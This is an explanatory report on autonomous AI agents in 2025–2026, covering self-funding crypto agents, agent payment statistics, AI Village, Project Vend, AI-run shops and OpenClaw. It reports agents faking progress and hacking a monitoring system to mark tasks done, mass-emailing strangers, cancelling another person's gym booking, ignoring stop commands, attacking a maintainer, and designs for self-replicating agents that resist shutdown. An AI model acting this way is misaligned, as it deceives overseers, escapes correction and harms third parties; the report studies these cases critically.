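The thefts so far seem to be mostly familiar crypto crimes with an AI in the middle. The stolen money was no harder to recover than in other crypto thefts, and the main novelty was that a thief could get it with a public post. Marino and Juels argue that agents still raise new problems because they can operate at a much larger scale than people, make mistakes of their own, and pursue money as a step towards some other goal. Their argument is stronger for Lobstar Wilde and the OpenAI model, where there was no human thief.

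The argument hardly applies to people who bought agent tokens, because they chose their trades and a bank would not have refunded them when the price fell.

Marino and Juels suggest several protections for agents with wallets, including spending limits, a second signature on payments and reversible transactions. Spending limits are the simplest, because they don't require anyone to change the blockchain or work out afterwards who was at fault. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have allowed Lobstar Wilde's intended $100 tip but blocked the larger transfer it made.

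## Self-funding: can an agent pay for its own running?

In most cases so far, sponsors, token buyers or the operator supplied the money in an agent's wallet. An agent that earned enough to cover its own costs could keep running after its operator lost interest. In February 2026 a developer announced that he had built such an agent. Published accounts describe a few agents that may have covered their costs for one to three weeks, but they give no good evidence that any agent has done so for longer.

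### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues call such a system a self-sovereign agent. They define it as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts online without continuing human participation. It needs four properties:

- operational independence: it does its work without a person watching in real time
- resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor
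- persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, so no single party can easily shut it down
- adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change

"Sovereign" here refers to resources and operation. The paper's scope is deliberately limited to agents whose top-level goals come from a developer, so an agent could have all four properties and still pursue a goal set by a person.

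The four levels add these properties in turn. At level 1, an agent can use tools, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computing. At level 2, it controls its own funds and covers its costs, but it still depends on a particular host or account and stops if that closes, even if it still has money. A level 3 agent can also copy itself to new machines faster than others can shut the copies down, and a level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code as conditions change.

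Level 2 therefore requires that the agent control the money and that enough money come in, two conditions that are easy to confuse.

### The break-even sum

Qu and colleagues write the second requirement as an inequality:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + retries

An agent's running costs include inference (calls to the model), paid tools such as search, hosting (a rented server and storage), fees for moving cryptocurrency, and calls wasted on failed attempts. Income and costs must be counted over the same period, such as a week.

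The paper mentions one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. It also cites the AI company MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026) gives a higher cost, as its writer, an OpenClaw user, spent more than $400 in a week on Claude alone.

| One week, running all day | MiniMax at $1 an hour | OpenClaw on Claude |
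|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200 | $200 |
| Model cost | $168 | more than $400 |
| Left for all other costs | $32 | a loss of more than $200 |
| Posts needed to pay for the model, at ten cents each | 1,680 | more than 4,000 |

The cheap version breaks even if the other four costs stay under $32, while the expensive one falls far short. Neither set of accounts belongs to a real agent. The revenue figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, the dollar an hour is a model company's figure for its own product, and the OpenClaw agent was a personal assistant that nobody had asked to earn money. The blog agent may also have needed only a few hours of computing to write its posts, which would make its margin much better than the table shows.

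The calculation also leaves out the person who opened the accounts and connected them to a payment service. One week's takings are a poor estimate of expected revenue, because the site that pays for the posts can change its rates or close the account. If one agent can turn $168 of computing into $200, thousands of others can try the same thing, but the number of readers will not grow to match.

Retries can cost more than they seem to. Some OpenClaw users lost $20 overnight because they had misconfigured the timer that wakes the agent, according to Hugging Face. Failed jobs cost even more. Manus, then among the best agents, succeeded at 2.5% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from freelance projects such as game development and architectural design. An agent that succeeds at one job in forty has to pay for forty attempts out of one fee. If each attempt took ten hours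 at a dollar an hour, a job would have to pay $400 just to cover the model. That score is about a year old, and agents have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what they could earn today. The benchmark also doesn't compare an agent's revenue with its costs, a gap that Qu and colleagues find in the field generally.

They concede that the difficulty of breaking even helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. They expect it to delay such agents rather than rule them out, since an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. The point about occasional profit is stronger than it first appears, because an agent with no work can stop calling the model and wait without spending money, while a business with rent and salaries can't do that for long.

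### The Automaton

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced on X that he had built "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as CryptoRank quotes him. He called it the Automaton. His project, Conway, is named after Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which simple rules produce complicated patterns.

Wen thought models were already capable of useful work but lacked permission to do it. Renting a server or buying a web address normally requires a person to log in or approve a payment. Conway gave the agent a crypto wallet and services it could pay for directly.

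The Automaton's behaviour depends on its balance. When money runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, runs less often and drops inessential tasks. When the balance is critical, it uses the model as little as possible while looking for any source of income. At zero it stops. It can edit its own code while running, but it can't change a protected set of rules, one of which limits it to honest work that others choose to pay for. The program logs every change, and the agent's creator may inspect the log. An agent that does well can create a "child" by renting a new machine, putting money in a second wallet and writing the child's opening prompt.

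Anyone can read and copy this program, but a page from the crypto exchange OKX describes Conway Cloud, which provides the services behind it, as closed-source and as the project's main commercial product. When an agent needed a model such as GPT-4o, its request went through Conway's server, which held the API keys and charged a fee. An agent could therefore pay for its model use without an OpenAI account, but only as long as Conway kept the server on.

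Blockworks' *Thursday links* found 42.17 USDC (a stablecoin worth about a dollar) in the wallet from which Wen's agent paid its expenses. At a dollar an hour, that would have lasted less than two days. Wen suggested that if the money ran out, the agent could start a business or bet on future events in prediction markets.

Two days after the announcement, Wen gave an interview that seems to conflict with the claim. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), thousands of automatons were running, and he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which they used up within minutes. He had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. If the digest is accurate, Wen was funding the agents himself and running out of money to do it.

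Wen was vague about which agents made a profit. He said an agent with a profitable method would not advertise it, just as human traders keep quiet about theirs. That is a fair point about trading, but an agent selling software has to tell customers it exists, and Wen could have shown one wallet with more money coming in than going out without revealing the method. He also expected results like those of start-ups, where most fail and a few grow very large. If so, a handful of failures proves little, but his announcement still needs one documented success to support it.

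Published accounts from users and agents are discouraging. One user told the project's developers that their agent had run for 14 days, completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing. One goal was "Create live proposal batch #265", and others involved compiling lists of prospects. The agent had no customers, so it kept producing unsolicited sales material and recorded each batch as a completed goal.

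*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post under the name of Fortune Cat, another agent on Conway Cloud, put the agent's balance at about $7.61 in credits after more than 230 hours. The balance doesn't show whether the agent earned the money or had it left over from its initial funding.

The website Build or Die publishes short epitaphs for agents that have exhausted their budgets. These agents also struggled to find paying customers. One woke more than 900 times to offer a service that nobody called, and another received five calls, all free. Their budgets were a few dollars or less, so they are better evidence of how agents fail when nobody knows about them than of what a well-funded agent could do.

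### Buterin's objections

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, answered Wen on 19 February with "Bro, this is wrong." He objected mainly to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. By "feedback distance" he seems to have meant the time and the number of machine steps between an AI's action and a person's chance to react.

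He thought that, for now, this led to slop, bulk content that solves nobody's problem and isn't even much fun. The agent with 265 batches of proposals fits that description, and a person who saw the first batch would have asked who it was for.

His more serious concern was that once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, a longer feedback distance raises the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. Qu and colleagues describe a less extreme risk. An agent that adjusts its methods to whatever brings in money may find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its operator never intended it. They think safety training makes this less likely but can't rule it out. A rule requiring honest work, like the Automaton's, also only helps if the model still follows it when the balance is near zero.

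Buterin also disputed that the agents were sovereign. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports his point that the models run at OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of centralised companies that Ethereum was created to oppose. Conway's own design confirms this dependence and adds another company between the agents and the model providers. The objection is weaker as a reason for alarm, because depending on two companies makes an agent easier to stop.

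According to TBPN Digest, Wen answered the safety worry by saying that people will build autonomous agents anyway, so it is better to build them in the open, where others can see what goes wrong. The public report of the 14-day run slightly supports his argument, because outsiders learned from it. But openness improves feedback only if somebody reads the logs and acts on them, and the Automaton's appeal was that it didn't require anyone to do so.

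### Counting payments between machines

Wen expects a "machine economy" larger than the human one, with agents as the main users of the internet. If agents were already earning money from one another, their payments should contain some trace of it. The Automaton paid through x402, a protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed and that went live in May 2025.

The name comes from 402, an old web status code that means "Payment Required" and that websites had hardly used. When a program requests something, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with code 402 and a price. The program resends the request with a signed permission to take that amount from its wallet. A company called a facilitator checks the permission, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The server then sends the forecast.

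Bank cards are poorly suited to such small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard card-processing charge of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent forecast would be about thirty times its price. This supports using a cheaper payment system, but not necessarily a blockchain. Allen and colleagues say the crypto industry still has to show with numbers that its payment systems serve agents better than centralised ones.

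TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) reports more than 100 million x402 transactions in under a year, but warns that a memecoin craze in late 2025 inflated the early counts. Ling, Zhou and colleagues, in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), and Hodge, in *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), a report from the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, tried to find out who was paying whom. The payments company Visa has also published totals, as has the data company Bitquery in *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

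| Count | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | Since May 2025, after adjustments | – | about $15 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days up to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
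| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

Bitquery's total is so much larger because it includes every payment of the same technical form, whereas Ling, Hodge and Jin counted only payments that went through known x402 facilitators. The difference comes from a few large transfers. On Base, Ling and colleagues found that including every payment of this form would add less than 3% to the number of payments but raise their total value from $44 million to $772 million. Bitquery attributes almost all of its $2.6 billion to a single bridge, a service for moving money between blockchains, and says the amount moved by agents was about the price of a used car.

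Ling and colleagues sorted the payments on Base by whether the money reached anyone else. In 21% of payments, the payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money went round a closed loop of wallets. These payments made up 54% of the value. Another 64% of payments were between wallets with signs of a link, such as a common source of funds. The remaining 15% might be ordinary trade. Independent trade was worth at most $20.3 million, and the researchers could trace only $187,861 to services listed in the protocol's main public catalogue.

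A link between two wallets doesn't prove cheating. A company that runs agents for its customers may fill all their wallets from one account, so the study calls payments between linked wallets internal, not fake. But someone who wanted a service to look busy could move money among their own wallets almost for free, because the facilitators paid the network fees, which came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments.

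Hodge instead looked for buyers that behaved like agents. He first removed wallets paying themselves, bulk payments from one or two sources, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the $52.7 million to $25.6 million. An ordinary script and an AI agent leave the same record on a blockchain, so he applied a generous test and a strict one. The generous test accepted payers whose average payment was under a dollar and whose amounts varied. The strict test also required months of activity and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Over 16 months, about $1.9 million (7.5% of the $25.6 million) passed the generous test and about $154,000 (0.6%) passed the strict one.

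The tests could easily miss real agents. Hodge acknowledges that an agent buying the same forecast at the same price every hour would look like a script. He still estimates that agents spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which matches the strict test. Running an agent at a dollar an hour costs about $720 a month, so that spending would support between seven and fifteen agents if all of it went to other agents. The generous test would raise that number to fewer than 200, whereas Wen's users had thousands of agents running within days.

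Most sellers also earned little. The catalogue that Ling and colleagues examined had 25,163 listings on Base but only 811 different recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10 in total. The median total income among the 624 was $3.96, enough for about four hours of MiniMax.

Jin and colleagues read their August data more favourably, as a market built on repeated small exchanges with a broad base of sellers. They counted 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, with an average of $7.58 per seller for the month. Five sellers for every buyer is unusual for a healthy market, though. They confirmed that each payment had taken place but did not check whether both sides belonged to the same person, which is the more important question given Ling's results.

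This rules out thousands of agents supporting themselves on payments from each other through x402 by the summer of 2026. It doesn't limit what agents can earn overall, because they can also sell to people and take payment by card.

### The nearest candidates

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* says a Japanese project gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, but the sixth, Sami, was supposedly still supporting itself as a freelancer five months later.

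A blog in the name of what appears to be the same agent, samiopenlife, contains a ledger that contradicts this. After 79 days the agent had spent $2,370, about $30 a day, and earned $50. One writing platform had banned its account and another had suspended it, a job market for agents had rejected all its bids, and it had earned nothing for weeks. At $30 a day, $600 would have run out in three weeks, so someone must have put in at least another $1,700 by day 79. On these figures, the agent did not support itself over that period, though its income may have picked up later. The ledger is self-reported, but an agent's promoters would have little reason to invent figures this bad.

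An agent called Wiz came closer to covering its costs. Its operators let it design and sell digital products, and its shop of six products took in $355 in three weeks. The operators reported a $45 loss, but they compared three weeks of sales with a full month of AI subscriptions, which cost $400. Per week, Wiz took in about $118 and its subscriptions cost about $92, not counting server and card payment charges. Three weeks is too short to show whether the sales would last or came from curiosity about a shop run by an AI. The operators next gave Wiz $50 for advertising.

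Truth Terminal has the strongest case on money alone, because its tokens were worth far more than it costs to run one open-weight model. Qu and colleagues count it as a partial example of what they describe, and observe that most agents of this kind have no income except from memecoins. Truth Terminal passes the break-even test, but people have always controlled its wallet, so it fails the requirement that an agent control its own funds.

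No agent is therefore known to have both earned its running costs and controlled the money for longer than a few weeks. One may exist unreported, since the operator of a profitable agent has good reason to keep quiet. To show that an agent funds itself, its operator would need to publish several months of income and expenses with no top-ups. The income would also have to come from wallets or customers with no link to the operator, who could otherwise make the agent look self-funding by buying what it sells.

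## Long-running agents under public observation: AI Village and Project Vend

Operators who claim that an agent runs by itself rarely publish enough for anyone to check. Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), in *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, searched for agents that held a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that outsiders could inspect. They found only a handful. (Zinner runs a newsletter with the bot that shares his byline, and they had hoped to find more company.)

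Two of the fullest records come from AI Village, which a non-profit runs as a public demonstration, and Project Vend, a shop in the office of the AI company Anthropic. In both, agents had ordinary jobs for weeks or months, and the organisers published a good deal about what went wrong.

### AI Village's first year

AI Village belongs to AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage that tries to show the public what AI can do. It started on 2 April 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, and two Anthropic models, versions 3.5 and 3.7 of Claude Sonnet. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and they shared a group chat, email and Google Docs. Anyone could watch their screens online. At first the agents ran for two hours a day. Kozobarich (2026), who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has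 since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

Sage's staff set most of the goals, which last one to three weeks each. Every few weeks the agents may choose their own goals, and one agent used the time to build a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day.

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. According to AI Digest, the agents raised $1,984 in 38 days for Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium. They struggled with email forms and file sharing, and tended to write documents about coordinating the work instead of asking people for money. (Claude models write these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.)

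The agents raised very little compared with the cost of the project. In the funding appeal *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, AI Digest's team of three asked for at least $800,000 for the year from May 2025, though this would also pay for other work. The agents were never meant to break even, and the donations went to the charities.

Later goals produced a few visible results. The agents opened competing merchandise stores and organised an event that brought 23 people to a park. AI Digest's *Village blog* sums up the event as "Dream big, hallucinate hard".

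The agents often reported things that had not happened. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* gives several examples. Claude Opus 4.1 announced good progress at matching pairs in a game of Mahjongg Solitaire, when it had only clicked on tiles that didn't match. OpenAI's o3 promised to fetch contacts from its "personal alumni Slack", which doesn't exist. Other agents skipped the work and hacked into a monitoring system to mark the task as complete. An operator who read only the agents' own progress reports would have believed all of this. An agent might also act on its false reports, since its next steps depend partly on its own notes.

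That seems to have happened in April 2026, when Sage marked the anniversary by setting newer agents the same fundraising goal. They chose Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest says they spent weeks celebrating that they had beaten the 2025 agents' total, which they mistakenly thought was $232, until Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, corrected them. The 2025 agents had raised more than eight times that amount.

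The newer agents raised less than the old ones, according to PulseAugur's *AI agents raise less money for charity despite increased capabilities*. This is weak evidence that better models are worse fundraisers, because there was only one attempt in each year and the first had the advantage of novelty, which matters a lot when people donate partly because an AI asked them to.

### The email to Rob Pike

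On 25 December 2025 Sage gave the agents the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". Several of them took this to mean thanking famous programmers by email. That evening (UTC), a Claude agent noted that it had found an address for Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go. It had added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, the code-hosting site, which makes the site show the author's email address. The agent then sent Pike a thank-you message, and he responded publicly with fury and swearing.

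According to the Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails, and two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also complained. After the complaints, the agents switched to writing frameworks for obtaining consent and built a prototype platform where people could opt in to receiving acts of kindness.

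It is unusually clear who decided what. Sage wrote the goal and gave the agents email accounts. The models interpreted kindness as sending emails, picked the recipients, found the addresses and wrote the messages, and nobody approved the messages before they went out. Outsiders know this because the Village's website sends viewers a detailed log. The programmer Willison saved the log and had a coding agent extract every entry about Pike in chronological order, with timestamps. Nobody could have done the same for the trading agents of 2025, because their public wallets didn't reveal how they made decisions.

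Public observation did not prevent the emails, however. Viewers could watch the agents' screens, but they could have stopped an email only if they had seen it before it was sent and had the power to block it.

Gizmodo reports that Binksmith acknowledged Pike had had "a strong negative experience". Cloud Summit's *When a Legend Says the F-Word to AI* quotes the organisers as saying that the agents had "only recently begun mass-emailing" and that the organisers had not grappled with the problem until then. They instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and conceded that they probably should have done so earlier.

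The Freysa game had shown that an instruction is a fairly weak remedy, and these agents had just interpreted "kindness" in a way Sage did not expect. A list of approved addresses would have been more reliable, but it would have made fundraising and event planning nearly impossible, since both depend on writing to strangers. One unwanted email is a small harm, but the recipients had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

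### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, began Project Vend by putting Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout. They called the agent Claudius. Customers knew it was an AI, and many of them tried to make it misbehave.

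In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model, called Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office chat system. Its emails to wholesalers actually went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the fridge.

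The shop lost money over about a month, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. Claudius missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost about $15 online. It said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

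Claudius's costliest mistakes came from giving customers what they asked for. An employee jokingly requested a tungsten cube, and others made similar requests. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, then bought a large batch of cubes and offered them at prices below what it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. One asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed with the objection and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

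On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the TV show. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team.

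Claudius recovered after inventing another event, a meeting with security. According to its notes, it learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It repeated this explanation to staff and went back to selling snacks. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the confusion or why it ended, but mentions that parts of the set-up were deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. Correction from real people seems to have made the confusion worse, which is a problem for anyone who plans to manage an agent by telling it when it is wrong.

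### Profit, with help

Anthropic published its report on the second phase, *Project Vend*, in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, a proper web browser and a display of what each item had cost, and it could collect payment before placing an order. It still had to buy everything through a person. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

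Anthropic gives much of the credit to procedure. It made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices, longer waits and fewer promises it couldn't keep. A second agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, also did well.

A third agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, was less useful. Its job was to set targets and stop the giveaways, and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. One of its messages about revenue gave the gap between $2,649.20 and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so the manager had the same weaknesses as the agent it managed. Some nights the two chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence",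 much as Ayrey's two instances of Claude had drifted into talking about religion in the Infinite Backrooms.

Staff found new ways to exploit the agents. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a vote on the CEO's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted his way. Claudius then declared a colleague called Mihir the actual head of the business, and the organisers had to take back control.

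The improvement in the office shop's profits is therefore hard to attribute. The models and tools were better, but Anthropic also says that its staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals and that the shop had a great deal of human support. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the agent more harshly when Anthropic let them run the machine in their newsroom. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

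### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved to real premises. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It then gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company card, $100,000 and the task of opening a profitable shop. Luna chose the stock, designed the logo and hired two people through job advertisements and video interviews. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the founders helped with the lease and permits, and that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day. One of the new employees came in at the last minute.

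By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the drop, but the published figures don't show whether rent comes out of that budget. The budget probably doesn't cover the employees' wages, since Andon Labs employs and pays them itself.

Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. A clerk whom Slashdot quotes from *IEEE Spectrum* felt that he more or less ran the shop himself while the AI kept a checklist. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Luna deals with suppliers and schedules, while the clerk decides what to do on the shop floor and sometimes ignores Luna's requests. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up an electrical cover built into the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster. He still calls Luna a decent manager because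 it is flexible about time off.

In August Luna became known as the AI that had fired a human. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

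The company's second business of 2026, a café in Stockholm, opened in mid-April under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until staff explained that they would probably explode. To avoid spoilage, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches instead of fresh ones. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700, but that less than $5,000 of its starting budget remained.

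In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except marketing. The founders wrote in a blog post, quoted by Observer, that AI-run businesses are coming anyway and that they would rather run the first ones themselves and monitor every interaction. In September 2026 they opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind their businesses, which partly supports Barmann's suspicion. But a company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to publish the story about the eggs.

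### Three meanings of "long-running"

The term "long-running", which people use for all these agents, can refer to calendar time, hours of activity, or the time an agent goes without human correction.

| Case | Calendar time | Activity | An error and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | April 2025 to at least mid-2026 | Two hours a day at first, later eight | False fundraising record: weeks |
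| Project Vend, first phase | About a month | Mostly in response to customers and stock | Belief that it was human: about a day |
| Andon Market | April to at least September 2026 | Daily management of a shop | Forgotten attendance policy: months |

Calendar time can overstate how active an agent was. During the Village's first fundraiser, each agent ran for two hours a day over 38 days, or at most 76 hours. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026, ran for 59 hours in under three days. An agent can also run for many hours without doing useful work, as Claudius and Cash did when they talked all night.

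In these cases, how long an agent went without human correction depended as much on how closely people were watching as on the agent's autonomy. It would be the best measure of autonomy for an agent that made no serious mistakes. Luna went for months without correction on attendance because nobody at Andon Labs stepped in, and the Village agents kept their false record until Binksmith noticed it. Claudius's confusion was much shorter, though staff challenged it almost at once without success.

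People at Andon Labs prompted the dismissal, reviewed it and carried it out, although the company's profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". Pion is meant to let other people hand a business over to agents in many more fields than Andon Labs could cover itself. Some of those operators will read the logs less carefully than Andon Labs, which studies agents for a living, so their agents will go longer without correction.

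## Responsibility: OpenClaw and the attack on a software maintainer

Sage and Andon Labs publicly identified themselves as the operators of their agents, so people knew where to send complaints. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular software, and nobody could tell him who operated it. The operator came forward anonymously six days later and denied ordering the attack.

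The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework that runs a model on a timer and lets it rewrite the description of its own character. An agent built this way can plausibly do things its operator never asked for, so an operator who did ask for them could blame the agent.

### How OpenClaw keeps an agent going

OpenClaw is a free program that people install on a computer they control, such as a spare Mac mini or a rented server. It connects a language model to messaging apps like WhatsApp and Telegram, so the user can give it instructions from a phone. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that runs several such agents, notes that an agent has its own files and keeps running when no one is talking to it.

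A timer makes this possible. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), documentation from that January, the program started a new turn every 30 minutes by default. It sent the model a standard message, telling it to read a checklist, consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check on its human during the day. That makes 48 turns a day for a user who may have typed nothing. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a later version, explains that a model with nothing to report answers with a fixed code, which the program discards. The later wake-up message also tells the model not to infer tasks from old conversations, so it has less scope to find work for itself. (OpenClaw has since replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs, but OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* still gives 30 minutes as the usual interval for the default check.)

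The agent's memory is a set of plain text files. One long-term file holds facts and decisions, and others hold dated notes. OpenClaw loads the long-term file and the last two days' notes at the start of a new session.

When a conversation within a session grows too long for the model to read, the program replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Willison quotes a user, Summer Yue, who had asked her agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her large inbox triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The instruction was no longer in the text the model was reading, so the agent began deleting her mail. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

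Each agent also has a file called SOUL.md, which describes its character and is added to the model's input. The default version, in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, describes the model as "becoming someone" and ends by calling the file "yours to evolve". The model is supposed to tell the user about any change. In ElizaOS, the operator writes the character file, but an OpenClaw agent can edit its own, so its later behaviour may depend on something the model wrote after reading a stranger's post.

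The default file does include some cautions. A February 2026 copy in *Interview with Creator of OpenClaw* tells the agent to be careful with external actions. The newer template tells it to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for.

### From a WhatsApp relay to 196,000 stars

Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw in November 2025 as a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. It was called Warelay, Clawdis, Clawdbot and Moltbot before it was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Willison reports that it had more than 114,000 GitHub stars when it was two months old, and 196,000 by 15 February. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, so these figures are a better measure of interest than of use. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the software had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but did not say how he knew.

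*The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), a post from the United Nations University, credits OpenClaw with making agents usable by people who weren't developers, because a user could run one by typing WhatsApp messages. Setting it up still took some effort, but many of the new operators had probably never had to think about what an unattended program might do in their name.

Many of them connected their agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in late January. Some observers took the posts as a sign that machines were conspiring against their makers. Willison told the *New York Times* that most of the posts were "complete slop", in which models replayed science fiction from their training data. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* adds that a huge amount of the activity was clearly human.

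The best-known estimate, from an early study at Tsinghua University, is that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. Shambaugh cites it in his fourth post on the case, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and notes that it is unclear what the 54% covers. Telling an agent to post a manifesto is different from typing it oneself.

Signing up for Moltbook required only an X account, which nobody had to verify, so readers could not tell whether a post came from an agent or, if it did, who owned the agent. The posts still mattered because other agents read them, and anything an agent reads can end up in its notes or its SOUL.md.

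### A place on a gym's waiting list

OpenClaw agents can also harm a stranger while doing an ordinary errand. In August 2026 Willison quoted a message that one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had sent to a user who was fourth on an Australian gym's waiting list. The agent had found that the gym's booking system let people cancel other people's reservations. It reported that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1", that the cancellation had gone through, and that the user was now third.

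The agent described this as a test, but it had removed a real person from the list. A careful human tester would have used a second account of their own. The quotation doesn't show whether the user had encouraged the agent to look for loopholes or had only asked for a place.

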